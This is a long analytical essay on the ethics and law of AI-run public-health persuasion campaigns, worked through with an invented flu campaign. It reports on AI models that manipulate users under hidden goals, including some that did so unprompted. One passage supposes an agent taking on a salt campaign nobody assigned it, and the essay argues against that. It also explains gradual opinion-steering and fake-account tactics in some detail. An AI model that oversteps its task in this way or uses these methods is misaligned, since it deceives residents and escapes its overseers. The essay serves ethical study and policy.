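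In more recent research with real people, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some read cards that favored one option, while others talked with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency. They gave the other version the hidden goal without those tactics and told it not to deceive anyone.

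In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for them, and 8.8% did when they hadn't. An AI system counted these replies, so some may have been included by mistake. But the result suggests that a department can't rule out manipulation just by leaving it out of the instructions.

Using more of these tactics did not reliably change more minds, since the two versions of the model were about equally successful in most comparisons. People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely when it maligned outsiders or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, they point to a limitation of rewarding adoption alone, which favors manipulation that works but does nothing to remove manipulation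 that doesn't. Residents could therefore face pressure that doesn't even help the campaign.

The model was least effective on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less helpful. When given only a hidden goal, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A department should therefore test its agent on its own subject with local people rather than rely on a developer's general safety score.

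These tests should measure what people believe as well as what they do. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives changed users' beliefs while giving everyday advice. The town could ask some residents, before and after they talk with the agent, how likely a vaccinated person is to catch flu. If their answers became less accurate, the agent would be misleading them even if each of its statements was true.

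### Moving opinions in small steps

An agent with a whole winter to work could also learn to move people gradually. Some researchers have calculated how to do this deliberately. Chen and Zaman (2025), in *Optimizing Influence Campaigns*, use a bounded-confidence model, in which people respond only to opinions fairly close to their own. Each person i has an opinion θᵢ, which changes at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = Σⱼ λⱼᵢ f(θⱼ − θᵢ).

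Here λⱼᵢ is how often person j posts something that person i sees. The function f gives the pull of j's opinion on i. If the distance between their opinions is at most ε, f equals that distance times ω, the strength of persuasion. Otherwise f is zero.

Suppose opinions about flu shots run from 0 to 1, Colin is at 0.3, and only posts within 0.2 of his opinion influence him. A post at 1, which urges everyone to get vaccinated, has no effect on him. A post at 0.5 pulls him the most because it is just within his limit. Once he has moved to 0.4, the agent can post at 0.6, and so on. Chen and Zaman found that this approach beat standard methods in simulations on real Twitter networks. They also explain how to get ChatGPT to write posts at a chosen point on the opinion scale.

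*Static and Dynamic Strategies for Influencing Opinions in Social Networks* (Tarantino, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 people who repeatedly moved toward the average opinion of contacts whose views were close enough to their own. Agents that argued for the extreme position of 1 from the start raised the average opinion from about 0.5 to only about 0.7, even when they made up 2% of the network. But a single well-placed agent that began at 0.5 and moved to 1 in steps drew at least 85% of people close to 1. Randomly placed agents also did very well with this strategy.

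These results depend on strong assumptions. The simulated people have no source of information outside the network, such as a doctor, and don't become suspicious when an account's opinion keeps shifting. No rival campaign pushes them the other way. Most importantly, they ignore any opinion beyond their limit, so an open appeal to people with distant opinions fails by definition.

A different assumption about how people form opinions can lead to a very different campaign. *Coarse targeting in social networks* (Li and Solimine, 2025) assumes that people average all the opinions they hear, however far from their own. The planner sends everyone the same message and decides only how much of it each person sees. Chen and Zaman agree that a direct appeal is best if people behave this way.

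Real people probably fall somewhere in between. Chen and Zaman cite a 2022 field experiment by Yang and colleagues in which accounts that gradually changed their stated opinions influenced people. But in the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation with a chatbot that argued against each person's view had a large effect. That would be hard to explain if people ignored all distant opinions.

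An agent that poses as undecided to gain Colin's trust, then steers him gradually, is lying about its position and hiding its plan. The tactic fails on both openness and truth, even if it works and each post is reasonable. An honest agent can still start with a point they agree on, such as that a sore arm is unpleasant, as long as it has already told him that it recommends the shot.

### Changing what people see in their feeds

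A system can also influence people by reordering other people's posts, without writing anything. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), 1,256 American users of X agreed to install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

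People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, though the plausible range was almost zero to 4 degrees, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer also reduced anger and sadness while people were using the site, but the researchers found no lasting effect on emotions. The study later appeared in *Science*.

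*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 presidential election. Some methods promoted constructive posts, while others added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Overall, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small amount. The gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmly toward their own, which someone who values party loyalty might not call an improvement.

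The researchers chose ten main outcomes in advance and detected effects on only three. One was that people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The trial's registry entry, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), lists mental health and support for partisan violence among the planned outcomes, and neither changed detectably. If the researchers had measured only polarization, the methods would have looked beneficial and harmless to users. Stray and colleagues advise anyone who uses such methods to watch for unintended harm.

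Participants in both trials had consented to changes in their feeds. A platform that made the same changes without telling anyone could easily escape notice, since 74.2% of people in the trial by Piccardi and colleagues noticed no effect on their experience. A feed has to have some order, but a platform can explain the order it chooses and let users turn it off.

Reranking can also send a false social signal even when every post is real. If a feed hides all hostile posts, users may think other people are friendlier than they are. If it favors posts from unusual Democrats and Republicans, users may think those views are typical. Sending the whole town the vaccination rate for Mill Street creates the same problem. A label explaining how the platform selected the posts would help users take the selection into account.

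### What to decide before the campaign starts

Officials should choose the main outcome before they see any results, and it should be as close as possible to what they want. For a flu campaign, that means recorded vaccinations, not bookings or friendly conversations. They also need to compare people the campaign has reached with similar people it has not yet reached, because some residents would have got the shot anyway.

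Designers should make it impossible for the agent to use forbidden means, rather than deduct points from its score when it does. If the agent can't send an unapproved claim, create a second account or contact someone who has said no, it can't learn that doing so raises its score. The agent could still combine approved claims in misleading ways, so people have to read some of the conversations. These reviewers should choose some conversations at random and others from groups that are easier to exploit, such as residents who are isolated or very anxious.

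The side effects to watch should include what residents believe about flu, how much they trust the department, and whether they still talk freely online. The last is included because total posting fell in the Nigerian campaign against ethnic hate.

A stopping rule sets in advance which results will pause or end the campaign. Without one, officials who have already gained 500 vaccinations may find reasons to tolerate a drop in trust that they would have rejected at the start. Officials should stop the campaign at once if serious harm occurs. To judge whether it is working, they should wait for dates chosen in advance, because if they check every day and stop at the first striking result, they may be reacting to chance.

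In the invented town, the department could start in a randomly chosen half of the neighborhoods and begin in the others two weeks later. It would compare recorded flu shots in the two halves, though friendships across neighborhoods would make the difference harder to measure. The agent could learn when to write and which approved facts to mention first, but it could not change the facts or leave out the shot's limitations. Each week, a doctor outside the campaign team would read 150 conversations, including some with isolated residents. The department would also survey residents about flu and their trust in its advice, and count posts in the town's online groups. The doctor would pause the agent the same day if it made an unapproved claim or kept pressing someone who had refused. The department would pause it if residents' beliefs about flu became less accurate, or if trust or online discussion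 fell by more than a tenth. It would measure that fall against neighborhoods still waiting to start or, once all had started, against levels before the campaign. The campaign would end after ten weeks even if vaccination was still below 55%, and the department would not loosen the rules to reach its target.

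## Getting permission and telling people

The department can ask each of its 200 first contacts to agree before they take part. Ruth the hairdresser can read its letter, ask questions and refuse. But the campaign succeeds only if she influences people like her friend Colin, and the department never asks him. In the Honduran villages, Airoldi and Christakis detected effects even on friends of friends of the counseled households. If each of the 200 first contacts knows ten people, and each of those knows nine others, the campaign could reach up to 2,000 people in one step and 18,000 more in two, which is more than the town's population. Even with a lot of overlap, the department would have to ask nearly everybody in town to get consent from everyone it might influence.

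Asking everyone for permission would not solve the problem. A letter asking Colin whether he minds hearing about flu shots is itself a message about flu shots. If he objected, it isn't clear what the department should do, because Ruth is entitled to tell a friend what she thinks. Colin can reasonably demand that the department not deceive him through her or organize his friends to wear him down, but not that it get his permission before she gives him her honest opinion. The lack of his consent is therefore not wrong in itself, but it means he has to rely on other safeguards.

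Individual consent also does little to protect people's data. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar point out that a predictive model may need data from only about a fifth of a population to make guesses about the rest. If 2,000 residents let the agent analyze their posts, it could use the little that the other 8,000 can't avoid revealing to guess which of them are hesitant, so a resident who refuses gains almost no privacy. Benn and Lazar conclude that communities have to decide together how anyone may use such data.

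### How researchers get permission from whole communities

Medical researchers face the same difficulty in cluster randomized trials, which randomly assign whole villages, schools or hospitals to a treatment. If a trial puts antismoking advertisements on local radio, nobody in town can opt out of living among people who heard them. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) contains 15 recommendations for such trials.

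They count someone as a research participant if researchers intend the treatment for that person or directly target the person's surroundings. People also count if researchers question them to collect data about them, or obtain private information that identifies them. No one else is a participant, even if the trial affects them. For example, patients don't become participants just because their doctor is trained as part of a trial, since the doctor must still act in their interest.

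Colin's position is less clear. Ruth is a little like the trained doctor, because she has heard the department's case and decides for herself what to tell Colin. But she has no professional duty to protect him, and the department wrote to her to reach people like him, so he could fairly be called a target. If the campaign were a research trial and the department looked up his vaccination record by name, he would clearly be a participant.

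Researchers need participants' consent unless an ethics committee waives it, which it may do if the study would not be feasible otherwise and its risks are no greater than those of daily life. Telling people about a study shows them respect even when consent is waived. Weijer and colleagues suggest that researchers consider doing this with leaflets or posters, and *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* makes the same argument about trials in routine medical care.

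Researchers have often asked gatekeepers, such as a mayor or a school principal, to consent on a community's behalf. Weijer and colleagues reject this as a substitute for individual consent. Someone who consents for another person should know that person's values well, and should normally do so only when that person is unable to decide. A mayor doesn't know the values of 10,000 adults, and nearly all of them can decide for themselves.

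A gatekeeper can still give or refuse permission for a trial that affects the community's shared interests. This permission is legitimate only if the gatekeeper's position includes the authority to make such decisions and the community's members recognize that authority. It can be hard to find anyone who meets both conditions. Experienced researchers interviewed for *Researchers' perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials* were unsure who could give permission for a municipality or a social group.

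Weijer and colleagues also recommend consulting the community through public meetings, advisory boards or local radio. Researchers can reject the advice if they have good reasons, so consultation can reveal an objection without giving anyone the power to stop the project.

The Honduras researchers used nearly all of these methods. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* (Oles, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team introduced the project to village leaders, got local approvals and used focus groups and interviews to improve the design. The Honduran health ministry and a Yale review board approved the data collection, and all participants gave informed consent.

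Of the people counted in the researchers' census, 5,720 (18.8%) did not take part. About 65% of these nonparticipants were men, compared with 42% of participants. They could avoid the surveys and the counseling, but they still lived among neighbors whose habits might be changing. The researchers planned to let participants name anyone in their village as a contact, so people who declined the survey could still appear in other people's answers (Shakya, Stafford and colleagues, 2017, *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change*).

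Shakya and colleagues also recognized that if a program changes what a village considers normal, people who keep the old habits may become isolated. Consent forms could not remove this risk. They planned to map the villages again after about two years and check whether people who had not adopted the new practices had formed separate groups. A town could similarly ask residents who skip the flu shot whether friends have started to avoid them.

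### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

In June 2014, Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory, and Jeffrey Hancock reported that they had altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread online. They had not asked the users for permission. The journal's editor soon attached a warning to the paper (Verma, 2014, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*).

The experiment ran for one week in January 2012. A program classified posts as positive or negative if they contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. Facebook hid some of friends' positive posts from one group of users and some of their negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends'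 pages.

| Posts Facebook hid | Change in positive words | Change in negative words | Change in total words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 points | −3.3% |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points | −0.3% |

The effects on emotional words were tiny. A change of 0.1 percentage points is one word in a thousand, and users wrote an average of about 200 words that week. Hiding positive posts therefore removed roughly one positive word for every five people. It also made people write less, which was a larger change. Words are a poor measure of feelings, since "not happy" contains a positive word, and people may match their friends' tone without sharing their mood. Kramer and colleagues replied that even the smallest effects matter on a site as large as Facebook, where they could alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

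The paper claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its review board did not need to oversee the experiment because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research with people. But he was concerned that the company might not have fully followed the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

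Weijer and colleagues would allow a waiver of consent only if a study's risk is small and the study would be infeasible without the waiver. Even if an ethics committee had judged the risk of Facebook's study small enough, the study would not have met the second condition, because Facebook can show a notice to any user. If a notice about emotions might have changed what people wrote, Facebook could have asked them to join a study of the News Feed without telling them which posts it would hide. Piccardi and colleagues later altered people's feeds on X with the users' consent, though in a much smaller study.

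Another defense is that Facebook alters feeds constantly anyway, because it has to leave out most of what friends post and keeps testing new ways of choosing what to show. Nautilus adds that the altered feeds hardly differed from what users might have seen in an ordinary week. *Please experiment on us*, by Collins, quotes an opinion piece in which Michelle Meyer and Christopher Chabris argue that companies, lawmakers and doctors "experiment" on people whenever they introduce something without knowing its consequences.

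Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to find it more suspicious to assign users at random to one of two versions than to give everyone one version without testing it. She considers this a mistake, since the test at least shows which version is better. Her argument fits the Facebook case fairly well, because nobody knew beforehand which feed would be better for users. Some researchers had suggested that friends' happy posts make people feel worse by comparison.

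But Meyer's argument covers only whether to test. If a company may give everyone version A or everyone version B, it is hard to see why it may not compare them, but this doesn't establish that the company may use either version without telling anyone. In The Atlantic's *The Test We Can—and Should—Run on Facebook*, Kate Crawford answered the claim that feeds are always changing by writing that the difference comes down to "power, deception and autonomy" (quoted in ayjay, 2014). Users who know that a company ranks posts to hold their attention still don't expect it to hide their friends' good news to see whether they become gloomier.

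Facebook apologized and promised to revise its internal reviews. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* notes that the outcry may have led companies to stop publishing such experiments without ending them. Users would then be no better protected, and the public would know less about what companies were doing. A critic of secret experiments should therefore want companies to disclose ordinary changes to their feeds as well as the ones they study.

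### Defending a method in public

If a campaign's organizers can't ask everyone for permission, they can at least consider whether they could explain the campaign to everyone. John Rawls held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that principles of justice must be ones everyone could know and accept as the public rules of their society. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein drew on this idea in *Nudge* (2008) for their publicity principle, which forbids a government from choosing a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens.

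At a town meeting, the department could easily defend writing first to people with many friends, but not inventing forty residents, because the invented residents would stop working once people knew they were fake. The test is good at catching methods that depend on secrecy like this. However, officials usually only imagine how residents would react, and they tend to overestimate how understanding residents would be. A department will learn more by publishing its methods before the campaign.

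Luc Bovens (2009), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, holds that a watchful person should, in principle, be able to recognize each instance of a government's influence. A general announcement isn't enough, because a government can be open about using a type of influence while nobody can tell when it is using it on them. Thaler and Sunstein similarly think a government should not use subliminal advertising, even if it announces the practice, because people can't see the advertisements and so can't monitor them.

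Labeling each automated account would meet Bovens's standard, but a general notice that some accounts in the town's groups are automated would not, because a resident still couldn't tell whether the friendly woman who recommends the shot is a real person.

His standard doesn't require a label on everything, since anyone who looks can see that a cafeteria has put the fruit at eye level. But even a watchful resident can't see what the agent tells other people in private, so the agent needs more disclosure than a poster does. The department has to be open with seeds if it wants to be open with their friends, because if Colin asks Ruth how she got involved, she can tell him only what the department has told her.

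Daniel Susser is one of the philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence. His paper *Ethical Considerations for Digitally Targeted Public Health Interventions* (Susser, 2020) recommends that each message make clear who is behind it, why the recipient was chosen, where to find more information and how to opt out of future messages. Campaigns are most likely to leave out why the recipient was chosen, as the Nigerian video about ethnic hate did.

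### Whether openness destroys the effect

Bovens suspected that nudges of this kind work best when people don't know about them. Experiments on default options, which take effect unless people choose something else, suggest that this is often untrue. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, gave people a hypothetical form about their medical care at the end of life, with either prolonging life or relieving pain already selected. The default still influenced people who had been told about it. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, used a default to raise contributions to climate protection. Telling people about the default's likely influence, its purpose or both did not detectably weaken its effect.

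Bots that cooperate with people can lose much more when people know they are bots. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation*, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. Each person played with either another person or a bot, and the researchers either told them the truth about which it was or lied. Bots that people believed to be human got more cooperation than real humans did. That advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing with a bot, and it did not return as the bots kept behaving well.

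Labels seem to do less damage to arguments. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some people an AI had written it, told others a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no detectable difference, though nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. In the studies Tomaino described in 2026, people who thought they were talking with an AI even changed their minds more.

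Vaccination may be a harder subject. In a 2023 study by Elise Karinshak, Hancock and others, people rated AI-written messages in favor of COVID-19 vaccination more highly than official ones, but liked messages less when a label attributed them to an AI. The study measured people's ratings, not whether they got vaccinated, so the department should expect a label to make its messages less effective but shouldn't assume that the effect is large.

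Labels may do more damage in the prisoner's dilemma because cooperating with a bot, unlike cooperating with a person, may help nobody. Players who stopped cooperating with labeled bots may have been prejudiced against machines, or may have lost a good reason to be generous.

If an effect disappears on disclosure, that is strong evidence of manipulation when the disclosed fact bears on people's reasons for acting, as it does with the forty invented neighbors. But an effect can also disappear when the hidden version wasn't manipulative. Residents might ignore a labeled message because they dislike AI, or because the label is so long that they stop reading.

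An effect that persists after disclosure isn't automatically acceptable either. The warehouse crew pressured their workmate openly, and labeling a speaker as an AI doesn't correct the speaker's false claims.

The department could measure how much less effective the letter is when it explains why people were chosen. Suppose that 5 in 100 people get the shot without any letter, 12 do after a letter without the explanation, and 9 do after a letter with it. The explanation then reduces the extra vaccinations from 7 to 4 per 100 people. To find out why, the department could try a shorter explanation or ask people what bothered them. Whatever the reason, it should send the letter that explains, so that nobody's choice depends on not knowing why the department wrote to them.

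### Who decides that a behavior is good for people

Even if a campaign is truthful, open and easy to decline, residents could still object that nobody had the authority to run it. Benn and Lazar help explain why this objection becomes more important as campaigns grow. They describe "stochastic manipulation," in which each message has only a small chance of changing any one person's behavior, but the messages together shift the behavior of a whole group. They think the individuals involved suffer no grave wrong, but they worry that a few people gain power over a population.

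A shift of one percentage point could decide a close local election. Honest messages can cause such a shift too, so the power to cause one is worth controlling even when nobody manipulates anyone. Benn and Lazar add that suspicion of such influence does harm even if the influence fails, because people stop trusting that their fellow citizens speak for themselves.

A health department has the best claim to run a flu campaign. Promoting vaccination is part of its job, elected officials supervise it, and residents can complain or vote those officials out. It meets both conditions Weijer and colleagues set for a gatekeeper, at least in neighborhoods where people accept its authority. But permission to promote flu shots doesn't include permission to map residents' friendships or try to make them more polite. Susser writes that people share information in one setting with expectations about who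 will use it, and warns health officials to be cautious about using it for targeting without clear and explicit consent.

A platform has more power than a health department but less right to use it to spread prosocial behavior. Nobody chose Facebook to influence how often people vote or how cheerful their friends seem. Users can leave, but Benn and Lazar doubt that leaving is a reasonable option for people who depend on the platform. The platform also knows how well its methods work, while everyone else has to guess. Even a reminder to vote, which almost everyone would support, could favor one party if the platform showed it only in some districts.

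A charity answers mainly to its donors and trustees. Like any group of citizens, it may argue openly for flu shots without asking the council. It needs permission when it goes beyond that, for example by using medical records or putting an automated account in someone else's online group. It also can't claim to speak for the town.

An AI agent that acts on its own judgment has the weakest claim. Suppose the town's agent notices that many residents eat too much salt and begins to mention this in conversations about flu. Even if it is right about salt, no one gave it the task, residents can't vote it out, and they may not know whom to complain to. If the same model runs campaigns in a thousand towns, it could make the same mistake in all of them. The agent should take its idea to the department and wait for an answer. Better medical judgment wouldn't change this, just as a doctor who is right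 about a treatment may not give it to a competent patient who refuses.

People also disagree about which behaviors are good. The Honduran program encouraged prenatal care, which few villagers would have opposed, but it also promoted modern family planning and delaying pregnancy until 18. Someone could accept every medical fact in the counseling and still object to contraception on religious grounds. Medical experts can determine how a practice affects health, but not how much a community should value health relative to its other values. Civility is even more open to dispute, since a campaign against angry posts could silence people who have good reason to be angry.

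Citizens can take part in these decisions without everyone having to agree. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* (Straub and Burton, 2025) recommends that paid, independently moderated juries of randomly chosen users examine proposed experiments. The juries would advise ethics committees, not replace them. In one of the cases that led to this proposal, which is close to the town's, researchers used automated accounts that passed as people on Twitter to spread friendly hashtags, including #getyourflushot. A jury could have told the researchers whether users thought the good cause excused the deception.

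Authority also requires that someone can check the campaign later. Susser suggests storing the messages and recording who saw them, so that auditors can find groups that received worse information or none. This record is sensitive because it could reveal who hesitated about a vaccine. The department should restrict access to the record and delete it after the audit.

### The cost of waiting for approval

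Requiring approval for helpful influence can lead to avoidable deaths. In the mid-2000s, Peter Pronovost and colleagues introduced a short checklist for inserting catheters in more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan, and bloodstream infections fell by up to two thirds. In late 2007, a federal office decided that the project was research and had broken the rules on ethics review and consent. The surgeon Atul Gawande protested in *The New York Times* that the decision would stop a program that was saving lives. A few months later, the office said hospitals could keep using the checklist and the original project would probably have qualified for a waiver of consent.

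Delay could matter for flu shots too. Suppose that four weeks of review means 100 fewer vaccinations before flu arrives, and that every 1,000 vaccinations prevent two hospital stays. The delay would lead to 0.2 extra hospital stays in the town on average. Across 30,000 such towns, that would be about 6,000 extra stays, and some of those patients would die. Defenders of fast action can add that people who spread false rumors about vaccines don't wait for approval.

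This is a good argument against slow or pointless review. Weijer and colleagues themselves recommend quicker review for low-risk trials, and a department can seek approval in summer, when a delay would do no harm. One review could also cover the same campaign in many towns. The argument is much weaker against any review at all, because a campaign large enough to prevent 6,000 hospital stays could also do a great deal of damage if it goes wrong. Straub and Burton describe a study in which 2,000 Twitter users were publicly corrected for posting false political news and went on to share more low-quality and toxic content.

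How much approval a campaign needs should depend on what it does. A nurse who tells her neighbors that the clinic is open on Saturday needs none. A department that puts up an honest poster needs little beyond its ordinary authority. An agent that chooses whom to approach, talks privately with thousands of people and learns from the results needs much more, because residents can't easily see what it is doing or correct it themselves.

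In the invented town, the department should ask the elected council in July to approve the goal, the methods and the stopping rules at a public meeting. Before the vote, a paid jury of 15 randomly chosen residents, including some who skip the shot, would question the department and publish its advice. If the council rejected that advice, it would have to explain why. In September, the department would put a one-page description of the campaign in every mailbox, with a phone number answered by a person. Any resident could tell the agent not to contact them or use their data, without giving a reason or losing access to the clinic. Ruth could still talk to Colin if he opted out, but the card she hands him would have the department's name on it and an explanation of how the department found her. The agent could suggest changes to the plan, but only the council could approve a new goal.

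## What laws, platforms and AI developers forbid

The flu campaign would need more than the town council's approval to be legal. A town in the European Union would have to follow the EU's AI Act, and one in California would have to follow a mix of state and federal rules. In either place, the department would also have to follow the terms of use of its social media platform and of the company that developed its language model. The EU's ban on AI manipulation would probably not stop the department from inventing forty residents, but more ordinary rules about labels and fake accounts are much more likely to.

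### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI since February 2025. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether to fine its public bodies. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the ban, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

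The ban applies to anyone who supplies or uses an AI system, including a health department. It covers a campaign only if the campaign uses a forbidden technique, the technique materially distorts people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The forbidden techniques are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques influence people without their noticing, for example by flashing images too quickly to see. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, often by exploiting a bias or a weakness. A technique can be manipulative even if the person notices it, as when an agent showers a lonely resident with affection that he can't easily resist. Deceptive techniques use false or misleading information, so inventing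 forty residents would be deceptive.

The ban applies even if nobody intends to manipulate. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training because they improve its results, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that intention isn't required. A department whose agent began to exaggerate therefore couldn't defend itself by pointing out that no one had told the agent to. The Commission makes some allowance for chatbots that occasionally invent facts, but less when people use them for sensitive subjects such as health.

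Material distortion means that a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they wouldn't otherwise have made. Authorities don't have to prove that anyone's behavior changed, only that the technique was likely to change it. They normally consider its effect on an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider its effect on one person if the manipulation is highly personalized. In the Commission's view, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might be affecting one's behavior. A resident who believes that forty neighbors have had the shot doesn't know how the system might be affecting their behavior.

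This element is hard to apply to a campaign that has a small effect on many people. The misleading sentence, for example, raised each resident's chance of getting the shot by two percentage points. The Commission requires a substantial impact on behavior, and the department could argue that two points is minor. A critic could reply that the Act also protects groups, and that about 120 people would have decided differently without the sentence. It isn't clear whether a court would measure the impact by the change in each person's chance or by the number of people who decided differently.

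The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it can fall on the person who was influenced or on someone else. To judge whether it is significant, the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't qualify, so a sore arm from the vaccine wouldn't. If the forty invented residents mainly lead more people to get a safe vaccine, the campaign is deceptive but probably outside the ban.

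One of the Commission's examples supports this reading. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people toward a healthier life and help them quit smoking. The ban doesn't cover the chatbot because the Commission considers significant harm unlikely, as any stress is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

A good aim does not guarantee the same result for the town. Suppose the invented residents claimed that the shot is safe for everyone, and a woman who once had a severe allergic reaction believed them. She could be seriously hurt, and the department could easily have foreseen it.

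Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a legal commentary, suggests that the guidelines may permit covert manipulation for a person's own benefit. That is probably right for many health campaigns, but the commentary's reason, which is that the ban requires an intention to cause harm, is doubtful. The Commission writes that manipulative techniques can fall under the ban without one. The ban depends on whether serious harm is likely, so a well-meaning department can still violate it by endangering people.

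The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people able to weigh it. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason. The Commission does not consider a language course that uses subliminal techniques manipulative if students know about the techniques and freely choose them. A campaign that fails the standard of lawful persuasion does not necessarily break the ban, because the ban does not cover manipulation that is unlikely to cause serious harm. The Act leaves most such manipulation to other laws.

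### Whether lost autonomy should count as harm

Some critics think that gap is a mistake. The Commission says the ban exists to protect people's autonomy and dignity, but the ban doesn't cover someone who loses only those. Medical law, by contrast, protects a competent patient's right to refuse treatment even when the treatment would help.

The Act's wording gives this view a little support. Its preamble, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, mentions significant harms "in particular" to physical or psychological health or financial interests. That phrase suggests the list is not exhaustive, so a lawyer could argue that it includes a serious loss of autonomy.

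The structure of the ban is a stronger argument against counting impaired decision-making as a significant harm. The Act already requires that a technique impair people's ability to make an informed decision. If that impairment were itself a significant harm, the separate harm requirement would be redundant. The Commission also says authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

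Lawmakers would therefore probably have to change the Act to protect autonomy for its own sake. Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI*, proposed revisions because they found its protection of autonomy inadequate, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* recommended covering manipulation of people's preferences as well as their behavior. Both proposals were based on drafts of the Act. Deleting the harm requirement would go too far, because a trivial trick in an advertisement could then lead to an enormous fine. A separate offense with smaller penalties would be better, at least for public bodies that deceive the people they serve.

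### What the EU requires people to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act is a bigger obstacle to a covert campaign, because it requires disclosure whether or not anyone is likely to be harmed. Most of its duties have applied since August 2, 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that amendments in force since July 27 delayed only the duty of generative AI developers to mark output in a form that software can detect. The delay gave systems already on the market before August 2 until December 2 to comply. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period is now over.

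The duty that matters most to the town is telling people when they are dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an AI agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The Commission lists bots on social networks among its examples. One clear notice at the start is usually enough, though conversations about health may need reminders. Calling the agent an "assistant" or disclosing that it is an AI only in the terms of use doesn't satisfy the duty.

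This duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A department that commissioned its own flu agent would probably count as a provider. The fine for breaking the disclosure rules can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is more.

A campaign must also label some of what it publishes. A realistic AI-made picture of a person can be a deep fake even if the person doesn't exist, so an invented neighbor's profile photo would need a label. AI-written text that informs the public about a matter such as public health needs one too, unless someone with relevant knowledge has properly reviewed it and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it.

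An official could try to use this exception by checking every post from the forty fake residents. But the Commission says that whoever holds editorial responsibility should be easy to identify and contact, and few people would believe the accounts belonged to neighbors if all forty listed the health department as their editor. The exception also applies only to published text, so each account would still have to disclose that it is an AI when it talked with real residents.

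The Act gives researchers more freedom by excluding AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of a study that tests whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. An experiment like the one on Change My View might claim this exclusion in the EU, unlike a campaign to vaccinate a town, but it would still have to follow research ethics rules.

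### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates platforms rather than the campaigns that use them. It forbids platforms from designing their sites in ways that deceive or manipulate users, and requires them to explain the main factors that determine what their recommender systems show. A platform that reordered feeds to make people more civil would therefore have to disclose this if civility were one of the main factors.

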